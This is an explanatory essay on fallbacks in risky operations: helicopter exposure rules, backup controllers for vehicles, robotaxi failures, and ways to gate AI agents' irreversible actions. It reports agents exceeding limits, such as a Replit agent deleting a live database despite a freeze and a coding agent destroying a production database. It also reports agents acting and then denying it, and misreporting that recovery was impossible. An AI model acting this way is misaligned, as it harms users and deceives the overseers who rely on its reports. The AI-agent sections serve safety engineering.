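The shortest flight is the safest for a passenger, but it is the only one that fails the hourly risk limit. Longer flights include the same five dangerous minutes, averaged over more hours in fairly safe conditions. Bradley notes that the hourly risk falls as the flight gets longer but does not treat this as a problem. An hourly rate is useful for comparing aircraft, but deciding whether to accept a particular gap also requires a limit on the gap itself. This is the best argument for keeping the 15-minute rule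 alongside the summed risk.

Averages can also hide who bears the risk, so Bradley's group assessed each route separately. An operator in northern Europe flies mostly in the dark in winter, and some places have persistently bad weather. The group therefore rejected a calculation based on averages, in which an engine fails once in 100,000 hours, half of all flying is at night, and the weather would make a forced landing hopeless on one night in ten. Multiplying these gives 0.5×10⁻⁶ per hour, comfortably within the target with no further precautions.

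### Who accepts the risk

The people who calculate the risk are seldom the only ones exposed to it. Pilots can learn the figures and refuse the work, though refusing has consequences for them. Passengers rarely know that an operator has an exposure approval, and people living under the flight path have no say.

Regulators limit this exposure mostly by placing stricter conditions on flights over towns. CASA approves an operator and a helicopter type, not a particular site, so it warns operators not to assume that every site is acceptable. An exposure that is reasonable at a rural heliport may not be in a dense city. Over populated areas, CASA recommends that the helicopter be light enough to climb at 8 percent on one engine, and it won't approve passenger flights with exposure at night unless the crew has night-vision equipment. The European rule goes further by requiring class 1 at built-up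 sites with nowhere safe to land, which amounts to refusing the exposure.

Hospitals are the main exception, and they show how hard a refusal is to maintain. Many hospital landing sites are too small or too closely surrounded by buildings for class 1. In January 2002, the JAA temporarily allowed flights to existing sites to continue, until the end of 2004. When some asked for an extension to 2009, the review committee refused because it wanted a permanent solution. But rebuilding the sites was expensive and sometimes impossible, and helicopters kept bringing patients.

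Under European rules, an approval for a site in use before 28 October 2014 does not expire as long as the obstacles around it do not get permanently worse. Approvals for newer sites expire on 25 May 2028. The helicopters must still be light enough to climb at 8 percent on one engine, and operators need a written procedure for each site that keeps the dangerous seconds to a minimum.

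## Enforcing a fallback automatically: backup controllers and their limits

A regulator approves a route or a landing site once, and crews then use it for years. An onboard computer can also test each move just before the vehicle makes it. It checks whether a backup controller, a simple program that engineers trust, could still bring the vehicle to safety after that move. If so, the vehicle carries on; otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

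### A complex controller and a simple one

The older form of this idea is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) later developed it into a general way of combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it consists of a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first wanted it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems.

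Lecture slides from Purdue University give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated primary controller written for the 777 and a secondary one based on the older 747's. A second copy of the new software would not have served the same purpose, because it would have had the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about replicating machine-learning components.

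Learned controllers are the main reason for the current interest in backup controllers. Nobody can fully verify most neural networks, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes limiting what the network may do rather than proving it correct. The switching rule then depends on which states the safe controller can recover from, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the rule's main constraint. Engineers can compute the recoverable states beforehand, which takes far more computation as the number of variables grows, or test single states while the vehicle is moving.

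### Testing one move ahead

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, took the second approach. Model predictive shielding (MPS) repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the main controller's next action.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup controller for up to *N* steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a state in which the backup can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a safe place, and passes through no unsafe state on the way, carry out the main controller's action.
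4. Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's action.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a barrier 32 metres away, and the main controller would hold that speed. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², which stops the car in 2 seconds and 10 metres. The monitor runs every half-second, so at 10 m/s the car travels 5 metres between checks.

| Distance to barrier | After another half-second at 10 m/s | If the car then brakes | Decision |
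|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 27 m | Stops 17 m short | Continue |
| 27 m | 22 m | Stops 12 m short | Continue |
| 22 m | 17 m | Stops 7 m short | Continue |
| 17 m | 12 m | Stops 2 m short | Continue |
| 12 m | 7 m | Hits the barrier | Brake now |

The car brakes at 12 metres and stops 2 metres short. A monitor that checked only the present state would not have detected the problem until 7 metres, when the car was too close to stop in time.

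The guarantee follows from repeating the test. The car starts in a state from which the backup works. Each main action leads to another such state, because the monitor has just tested it, and each backup action continues a recovery that the monitor has already simulated. If *N* is too small for the simulated car to stop, or the computer runs out of time, the test fails and the car brakes safely, though perhaps unnecessarily. The main controller can take over again as soon as a test succeeds, so the car need not stop completely if the barrier lifts.

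Bastani's proof assumes that the computer can predict the vehicle's motion exactly and that its sensors are accurate. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) adapts the method to motion with some randomness. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains a related design, the predictive safety filter, which changes the main controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it.

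### Covered throughout, or covered at the end

If the barrier is replaced with a railway level crossing and no train is in sight, braking is still the backup, but the car must not stop on the tracks. The tracks are 10 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, so the car is clear once its front is 15 metres past the near edge.

At 10 m/s, a car can stop before the tracks if its front is at least 10 metres short of them, and beyond the tracks if its front is at least 5 metres past the near edge. If it brakes in the 15 metres between those points, it stops on the tracks. The car takes 1.5 seconds to cover that stretch. Better brakes would move the stretch farther along the road without shortening it, because they shift both ends equally.

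Whether a monitor lets the car cross depends on which of two requirements it enforces. Let *R* be the set of states from which the backup works, and let *x*(*t*) be the car's state during a segment that lasts *T* seconds.

- **Coverage throughout:** *x*(*t*) is in *R* at every moment from 0 to *T*.
- **Coverage at the end:** *x*(*T*) is in *R*, and nothing goes wrong on the way if the car moves as predicted.

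MPS nearly ensures a fallback throughout, because it requires a working backup after every half-second, and it stops the car in front of the tracks. But it checks only at those moments, and a car crossing at 35 m/s spends 0.43 seconds in the gap, which can fall entirely between two checks.

The *gatekeeper* algorithm checks that a trajectory ends with a fallback available. It builds candidate trajectories that follow the main plan until a switching time and the backup controller after that. A candidate is valid if it is safe throughout and ends in a place where the backup controller can keep the vehicle. In the version that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares with model predictive shielding (MPS), the algorithm tries switching times from latest to earliest and uses the first that gives a valid candidate. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) tested *gatekeeper*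 on a quadrotor that sensed obstacles in flight.

At the level crossing, switching after half a second or one second would leave the car on the tracks, but switching after 1.5 seconds would not, so gatekeeper lets the car cross if it checks switching times at least that far ahead. A car that starts from a standstill at the tracks and accelerates at 2 m/s² needs longer, about 3.3 seconds, before braking would stop it beyond them.

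| | MPS, 0.5 s ahead | gatekeeper, up to 2 s ahead | gatekeeper, up to 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching at 10 m/s | Stops before the tracks | Crosses | Crosses |
| Standing at the tracks | Never starts | Never starts | Crosses |

The vehicle that never starts is working as designed. If no route satisfies the monitor's requirement, the monitor always selects the backup, which here is to stand still. Bastani noted an extreme case in which the backup can hold a robot at rest but cannot stop a moving one, so "the robot will never move". At the crossing, the backup can stop a moving car, but every way across includes a stretch with no fallback. Looking further ahead helps only because it weakens the requirement.

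The weaker requirement protects against some failures but not others. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, explain that the vehicle stores its latest valid trajectory, including the backup at the end, and follows it until a new valid one replaces it. If the planning software crashes halfway across, the car still has a fallback because it can finish crossing and then stop. But the safety proof assumes that the predictions are correct, so it no longer applies if somebody unexpectedly steps into the road beyond the tracks. The stored trajectory is then unsafe, and braking would stop the car in the path of any train that comes.

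### Recent tests

Kim and colleagues also showed that in every state where MPS leaves the main controller alone, gatekeeper does too, provided gatekeeper looks at least one update ahead. They then compared both in simulation with a third method, backup control barrier functions, which adjusts each command just enough to keep the vehicle in the states from which the backup works.

In one test, a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway with a side pocket it could pull into, while an obstacle as wide as the hallway moved through at twice the robot's top speed. In the other, a car drove in a clear lane next to an occupied one, and the backup was to change to an empty lane farther over. The figures are averages over five trials.

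| Method | Hallway: main controller in charge | Reached the goal? | Highway: main controller in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier functions | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| MPS | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The robots using the first two methods kept retreating to the pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot waited there for the obstacle to pass once, then left for the goal. Gatekeeper looked up to 10 seconds ahead and approved 6 seconds on average, compared with 0.06 for MPS. Testing the switching times in parallel cut its computing time from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds, about the same as MPS.

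On the highway this looks like a pure gain, because the other methods made the car change lanes when its own lane was clear. The gain is less clear in the hallway, where the obstacle would hit a robot that stalled too far from both the pocket and the goal. The simulation included no stalls. Kim and colleagues call the extra interventions of MPS conservatism, which is fair if the robot's motors are reliable and the obstacle moves on schedule.

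Agrawal and Panagou simulated three aircraft flying in formation past 24 zones they had to avoid. Of the three methods compared, only gatekeeper had no violations, and it needed 3.61 seconds of computing in total. Full trajectory optimisation took 302.65 seconds, and its trajectories still entered some zones. The simulation did not include wind, other disturbances, or collisions between the aircraft.

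In all these methods, a poor backup controller or a poor model of the vehicle shrinks the set of recoverable states. If gatekeeper uses a short prediction horizon or tries too few switching times, it behaves almost like MPS.

### Exceptions with a limit

gatekeeper permits a gap but puts no price on it. Its only limit is how far ahead it looks, and it prefers the latest switching time, so it may commit the vehicle for longer than the task needs. Some other methods do set a limit, though on different things.

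*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) accounts for uncertainty about the vehicle's motion. The learned controller may act if, after its next action, the backup would recover the vehicle with probability at least 1 − ε_*t*. The tolerances ε_*t* for all steps add up to a total risk budget, ε. If ε is 1 percent and is split equally over 1,000 steps, each step's tolerance is one in 100,000.

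This budget rules out the level crossing because it counts the chance that the backup would fail if it had to take over, which is close to 1 on the approach to the tracks. Aviation's risk budgets also multiply by the probability of a failure during the exposure. Goodall's bound omits that factor because it protects against a learned controller that might need overriding at any moment.

*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) instead limits how often a robot chooses wrongly. A damaged robot makes two fairly safe test moves, then chooses one of three routes or declines to go. It takes a route only if the route's score beats the score for declining by a set margin. The margin is set from data on 100 robots so that the expected share of missions on which the robot picks an infeasible route stays within a target such as 5 percent. A route is infeasible if its chance of success is below 70 percent.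 A route of three stretches, each with a 90 percent chance of success, has a 73 percent chance overall and so counts as feasible. A robot can therefore meet the 5 percent target and still fail on far more than 5 percent of its missions. A robot that always declined would also meet the target.

The emergency-landing calculation described earlier, from *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, penalises time outside the normal limits but still requires that the aircraft be able to land under the worst possible disturbances.

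None of these limits the time spent in a known gap, but gatekeeper's parallel version already produces most of the information needed to do so. If a late switching time is valid and some earlier ones are not, the invalid ones mark the moments when the backup would fail. At the crossing, those moments add up to about 1.5 seconds. If something forces an emergency stop once in 10 hours of driving, the chance that it happens in that gap is 1.5/36,000, or one in 24,000, and a collision would also require a train to be coming. An operator could compare that probability with an acceptable limit before letting the car cross.

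### Places where stopping is dangerous

Every guarantee so far depends on a list of places where the vehicle can safely stop. If the list includes an unsafe place, the monitor may approve a recovery that ends there.

Stopping is not always a safe fallback for a train, and railways mark some stretches of line, often in tunnels or on viaducts, as *non-stopping areas*, where the driver should avoid stopping because passengers could not easily get out. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014*, on safety in railway tunnels, describes what should happen when a train catches fire. The alarm goes to the driver, the crew shut down the ventilation so that smoke does not spread, and the train leaves the tunnel whenever possible. On some trains, passengers meanwhile move to a part that protects them from the fire and its fumes.

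Suppose a train catches fire 2 kilometres into a 10-kilometre tunnel while travelling at 80 km/h. It can stop in under half a minute, but the passengers would then be standing in smoke. Driving out takes six minutes, so that fallback works only if the burning train can keep running that long. An alarm that applied the brakes automatically would remove the better option. If there is an obstacle on the track, the driver has to stop even in a tunnel.

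Marking a place as unsafe to stop in means that braking is no longer a safe fallback just before it, as at the level crossing. If the designer forgets to mark the tracks, the monitor can stop a car on them. If the tracks are marked but braking is the only backup, the car may never cross. Adding a second backup, which keeps the car going until it is clear, solves both problems as long as the way ahead stays open.

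For a single robotaxi on an ordinary street, stopping and asking a remote operator for help is a reasonable fallback. In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to more than 130,000 customers and put the traffic lights out. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dead signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many of them stopped and did not move on. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that the remote support service was overloaded. The cars made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a fire crew on its way to the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times.

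Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, so there were roughly two long stops per car. The fallback depended on a shared service, and one power cut made all the cars need it at once. In an invented example, 20 operators who each take five minutes per car can release 240 cars an hour. That is plenty on a normal day, but if 240 cars stop together, the last one waits an hour. A monitor that tests each car separately cannot detect this problem, because a stop is acceptable unless several hundred other cars stop at the same time. Waymo suspended its ride service that day. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a similar case in Wuhan, where a malfunction left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road.

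Designers can give the car another fallback, pulling over, but it then has to choose correctly between the two. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging the woman 20 feet while she was pinned underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

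The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). After the impact, the car misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own location, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Cruise recalled the software, which was on 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, quotes the company as saying that the defect could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

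Pulling over is sensible after a light knock from the side, because it clears the lane, but it is the worst response when a person is under the car. Like the pilots at Willow Run, the software had seconds to identify the failure, but the consequences of a mistake were easier to compare. Moving by mistake can kill someone, while staying put by mistake blocks a lane until somebody comes. After an impact with anything the car cannot then locate, staying still is the better default, even though the blackout showed that it causes problems too.

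Some newer systems choose among several fallbacks as the situation changes. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes one called FORTRESS. In one test, a drone using FORTRESS planned to land on the ground while avoiding a skydiver and a falling box, then switched to landing on a building as they descended and blocked the way. FORTRESS found a safe plan for landing on roofs more than 90 percent of the time, whereas a simpler system that treated every detected object as something to avoid often found none. FORTRESS failed when something unsafe occupied every roof.

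## Sorting and gating an AI agent's irreversible actions

Unlike a car on a level crossing, an AI agent that works with files and accounts can nearly always stop where it is, but stopping doesn't undo the steps it has already taken. Before each step, it helps to ask what somebody could still do if the step turned out to be wrong.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world.

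| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | An exact opposite exists | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | No exact opposite, but a further action can make the result acceptable | Sending an email and then a correction, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs far too much | A settled payment, deleting data that has no backup |

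A reversible action leaves a fallback and an irreversible one does not, but whether a compensable action leaves one depends on what outcome counts as acceptable. A follow-up email is good enough to correct a wrong meeting time, but it does little if the first email disclosed a patient's records, because nobody can make the recipient forget them. Disclosing data is therefore usually irreversible, though a leaked password is a partial exception because its owner can change it.

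An action's class also depends on when the agent takes it. Deleting a file is reversible while another copy exists. A bank can often stop a payment until it settles. A program can abandon changes to database rows before it commits them, but undoing them afterwards requires a backup or a log. Each action has its own point of no return, so a fixed label on the "delete" or "pay" tool will sometimes be wrong. Even the first class is slightly too broad. Zhai and colleagues include fetching a web page in it, but the requested address can carry a secret to whoever runs the site.

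Researchers have also tried to learn reversibility from experience. A 2021 method by Nathan Grinsztajn and others, cited in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), estimates how likely one event is to come before another. If intact vases always come before broken ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. The method suits a simulator, where an agent can break thousands of vases. For a company's live database, it is safer to label irreversible actions by hand.

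### How many actions are irreversible?

Zhai and colleagues define a task's *reversibility ratio* as the share of its available tools that fall in the first two classes. They conclude that a run of *n* steps on a task with ratio ρ should contain at least (1 − ρ)·*n* actions that are costly or impossible to undo. This bound holds only if the agent uses the risky tools at least as often as the others. An agent with one tool for reading and one for sending has a ratio of one half, but it may read 50 pages before it sends one message.

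Field data suggest that irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy estimated that about 0.8 percent of agent actions on its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because one of Anthropic's own models classified the actions, and the company could not see everything that its customers' systems did with the results. If irreversible actions are that rare, checking each one would take little effort, provided the software can identify them.

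### What agents do when they should stop

A check outside the agent would matter less if agents reliably held back on their own. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should do one of them, but in the other, a problem such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or contradictory records makes the job wrong or harmful, and the agent should refuse or ask. It scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25 percent.

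Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4. The average was 45.7. The models completed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1 percent of those they should have left alone. They refused about as often when acting would change the environment (63 percent) as when the task only called for a report (62 percent).

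Sometimes the agent noticed the problem too late. In one task the user asked for a flight to be cancelled and rebooked under contradictory conditions, and seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the payment failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 74 percent of the failures where the agent could discover the problem only while working, it had already received the evidence from a tool but carried on.

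In about 2.6 percent of all runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed it hadn't. That share is small, but a user who reads such a claim has no reason to start repairs while they might still work.

A language model wrote these artificial tasks, other models checked them, and each tested model attempted each task once. Three people examined 100 of the pairs and judged between 94 and 98 percent of them well designed. Half of the tasks are traps, far more than an agent would meet in ordinary work, so the failure rates don't carry over to daily use. Companies have since released newer models, but these won't necessarily do better. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at declining them.

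In the flight case, the agent can reserve the new seat before cancelling the old one, so that the two bookings overlap. Software around the agent can enforce this order by refusing the cancellation until the new reservation exists, so the remedy doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### Copies that survive the mistake

The simplest protection is to save the state before a risky step. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's working context and environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one. Restoring only the files would leave the agent with a record of changes that no longer exist.

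A snapshot restores only what it contains. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a bad step in five prepared tasks, rolled it back and checked whether the work could continue. They compared their own system with Git, the program most developers use to keep versions of their code, and repeated the tests to get 15 trials for each method.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Differences left (median) | Work could continue |
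|---|---|---|---|
| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.3 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |

Git's ordinary commands ignore untracked files, so the files created by the bad step stayed behind. Cleaning removed them but did not restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback was quick because Cordon had done much of the work beforehand. Including the failed step and the check afterwards, Cordon took 179 milliseconds and Git about 100, a small difference compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

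Few other researchers have tested recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27, about 6 percent, offer any way to roll back decisions that the stored information affected, and none reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it takes. The researchers didn't cover the whole field, but they searched deliberately for work on rollback and related safeguards, so a broader sample might well have contained a smaller share.

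An operator can be wrong about whether a backup exists. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had declared a freeze on changes. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to delete the data. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. He would have lost this fallback if he had believed the agent. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones.

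In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud servers for another website. He managed the servers with Terraform, a tool that keeps a record of what it has built and can remove everything on that record with one command. The record was missing from his new computer, so the tool built duplicates. While removing the duplicates, the agent loaded an old record that described the live teaching site and ran the removal command. This deleted the database holding two and a half years of students' submissions, along with the cloud provider's automatic backups of it. The provider's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it about a day later.

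Grigorev had assumed the automatic backups were his fallback. They would have helped if a disk had failed or a program had corrupted some rows, but the command that removed the database also removed them. For this failure, the database had always been an uncovered state. A copy protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent lacks permission to delete it, for instance because it belongs to a separate account. Someone also has to test restoring it from time to time, since it may be incomplete or months old.

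An agent with a working snapshot need not restart the whole task when something changes. Zhai and colleagues tested a method for handling users who change their minds partway through a task. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for everything from there on, and keeps the earlier work. On simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.8 completed steps per run, while restarting from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded 11.4. Neither approach matched the 3.79 scored by an agent that knew the new instructions from the start. All the tools were simulated, and real services such as airlines may not allow cancellations as readily.

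### Holding messages and payments back

Restoring a snapshot cannot unsend an email, but the agent's software can hold the email in an outbox until the whole task has passed a check, much as a cash machine waits for the transaction to commit before dispensing money. In Cordon, the agent edits a private copy of its files, and the system holds back its messages and other outside effects. The system also records which results came from which earlier ones. When the task is finished, Cordon checks the edits, the held effects and these records together, then either makes the changes and sends the messages or discards everything.

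Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a server failure by reading logs, summarising them and drafting a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the logs happen to contain a secret access key, which may pass through the summary into the message. A filter that looks only for the exact key could miss it after rewording.

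The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks that combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The comparison may favour Cordon, because the researchers built the tasks around the kind of problem it can detect and adapted the competing defences themselves. More encouragingly, the agent did no worse at ordinary work with Cordon. Its success rate rose from 87.5 to 90 percent on a subset of one standard set of harmless tasks and stayed at 100 percent on a subset of another.

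Cordon covers only tools whose effects it can observe, and blocks others or records them as exceptions. It can't recall a message after releasing it. If the computer crashes during the release, Cordon doesn't resend anything unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed, because paying twice can be as bad as not paying. If the crash happens while the agent's commands are still running, a person may have to work out how far they got.

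Holding effects back is also harder when the agent needs a reply to continue. Suppose it has to book a flight before it can choose a hotel, because only the airline's confirmation fixes the arrival time. The booking must leave the outbox halfway through the task, before the final check, so the planner has to split the task in two and check the first part separately.

### Waiting until the facts are settled

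An action can also be wrong because it is based on incorrect information. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that looks up order 841 and notes that the customer is eligible for a refund. Other agents may use the same memory, so if the lookup was out of date, a refund could go out before anybody corrects the note.

MemTX treats each new note as tentative. Before accepting a note, it checks the evidence, whether the note is still valid, whether it conflicts with another, and whether anyone has withdrawn something it was based on. While a relevant note is still tentative, MemTX blocks irreversible tools such as refunds and outgoing emails. If somebody later withdraws an accepted note, MemTX traces what followed from it, cancels what it can, and marks as leaked any refunds that have already gone out.

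Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 cases: 60 traps and 30 legitimate tasks that a system could fail by blocking too much. MemTX had the highest success rate with four of the five language models, between 81 and 96 percent. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX succeeded in 75.6 percent of cases and a version of Cordon that the researchers extended succeeded in 77.8 percent, a difference too small to mean much. They also ran 24 refund episodes in which acting on a wrong value counted as harm. MemTX caused no harm with any model. With GPT-5.5, the extended Cordon completed half of the episodes and caused harm in a quarter.

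A second, harder set of 56 cases exposed two weaknesses in MemTX. In one group, the agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from, then acted on it. MemTX relies on such records to trace information, and it failed all of these cases, as did every other system. In another group, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, but the agent submitted it again. Because the newer information was already in memory when the second attempt began, the note no longer counted as late and could get through.

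The strictest version of the gate, for tasks with outside effects, requires at least one note to have passed every check. That note doesn't have to be the one the action depends on, so a verified delivery address could in principle let through a refund based on an unverified claim. The main tests used only the weaker version. Li and colleagues also checked 5.5 million possible states of the protocol by computer and found no violation of its rules, but such a check cannot show that the rules are right.

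MemTX gives each tool a fixed label, reversible or irreversible. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this misses the moment when a refund settles.

### Working out the way back first

Before the agent changes anything, POLAR uses a handwritten table of tools to look for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It scores each undoing step between 0 and 1. In the tests, an exact inverse scored about 1, a cancellation with some loss scored 0.81 or 0.855, and an irreversible step scored 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks any change that scores below 0.80. Two exact inverses and a cancellation scored at 0.81 therefore pass, but adding an irreversible step lowers the score to 0.

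Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. Five of the six models did worse in the shop, one by 0.24.

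In the shop results, POLAR probably blocked many legitimate actions because it treated irreversible actions as forbidden. The tool it blocked most often was the one for returning delivered goods. It blocked one model's calls to that tool 150 times, and many customers presumably did want to return their purchases. Nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the number of accidents that POLAR prevented is unknown.

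It is also unclear whether finding the recovery sequence helped. When the researchers removed most of the table, so that the system blocked nearly every change for the airline, the gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full table. The weaker models may do better just because something stops them from changing bookings. The system also never carries out the recovery or simulates the complete result, so a sequence that looks sound in the table may fail in practice.

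A recovery sequence may still help the person who has to approve the action. "Cancelling this costs $75 until Friday" is easier to judge than a bare request for permission. But if the table lists a way to undo an action and omits a side effect that nobody can undo, POLAR may approve the action.

### Asking a person

Only a person can settle some of these cases. Whether a return is a mistake depends on what the customer wants, which no table of tools contains. A person can also notice that an email is going to the wrong client, even if every step that produced it was valid.

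People get used to permission requests, however. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of them. That doesn't prove inattention, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, but someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests is likely to read the next one less carefully. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in. This works well for edits they can reverse, but a deletion that takes one second is over before anyone can interrupt it.

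In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible, and asks the user about all 1,000. If the user reads one request in five properly, they will examine one or two of the irreversible actions. If the agent asks only about the irreversible actions, the user has eight requests to read and may read them all. But the software has to recognise which actions are irreversible. If it mistakes two of the eight for harmless, the user never sees those two, but can still examine the other six.

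What an approval request shows matters as much as how many requests the user gets. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a routine-looking helper command that also wrote to a file controlling remote access to the computer. A user who saw only the command had no reason to object. Cordon runs commands on a copy first, so it can show the actual change, or report that a cleanup would delete hundreds of files. This information should come from the system's own records, not the agent's description. Lemkin's agent told him something false about what he could restore, and an agent that has misunderstood the task will also describe its next step wrongly.

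The user's answer must also be interpreted carefully. One version of POLAR looks for a word of consent in the user's recent messages, and Kang and colleagues warn that they have not tested how it handles negation in other languages. A reply such as "yes, but not that one" could cause a similar problem in English. A button that names the action and its target is safer. Cordon also limits each approval to one action, one destination and a period of time, so approving one payment does not approve the next.

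If nobody answers a request for permission, the agent should wait, because waiting usually only delays the task. But waiting can do harm when the agent is partway through a task. An agent that cancels a flight and then waits for permission to buy another leaves its user without a seat, so it has to ask before cancelling.

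## Approving an AI plan segment that has no fallback

Approving actions one at a time works when somebody can judge each action separately. In the plan for a longer job, every step may look sensible even though nobody could recover if the work failed halfway. Whoever approves a plan segment therefore needs to know whether it contains a stretch with no fallback, and what to do if it does.

### Planners, evaluators and executors

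Some researchers have proposed dividing long jobs among separate AI systems. Eric Drexler of the University of Oxford calls his version the open agency model. People state a goal, and several AI models propose plans for it. Other systems compare the plans and help people choose one. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler's small example is a travel assistant that suggests trips and then books them. He argues that people can also read a plan written for others to carry out, and that separating the roles limits the damage when an AI does only roughly what people intended.

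A reader commenting on Drexler's post *The Open Agency Model* objected that a single agent can also have time and budget limits. That is true, and the limits are useful in either design if something other than the planner enforces them. The same reader argued that a written plan is weak evidence unless somebody also examines the model's internal activity for signs of deception while it writes the plan. This objection is more serious, because an approver who sees only the plan cannot tell what it leaves out.

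David Dalrymple (davidad) wanted a stronger guarantee and published a first draft of his plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in 2022. According to a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, a later proposal, AI systems close to human-level general ability would help build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would then train an AI inside it and prove that the AI respects broad human preferences and avoids catastrophes.

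Dalrymple and a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell generalized the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their version has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. By March 2024, Dalrymple thought his plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had made his first draft largely outdated.

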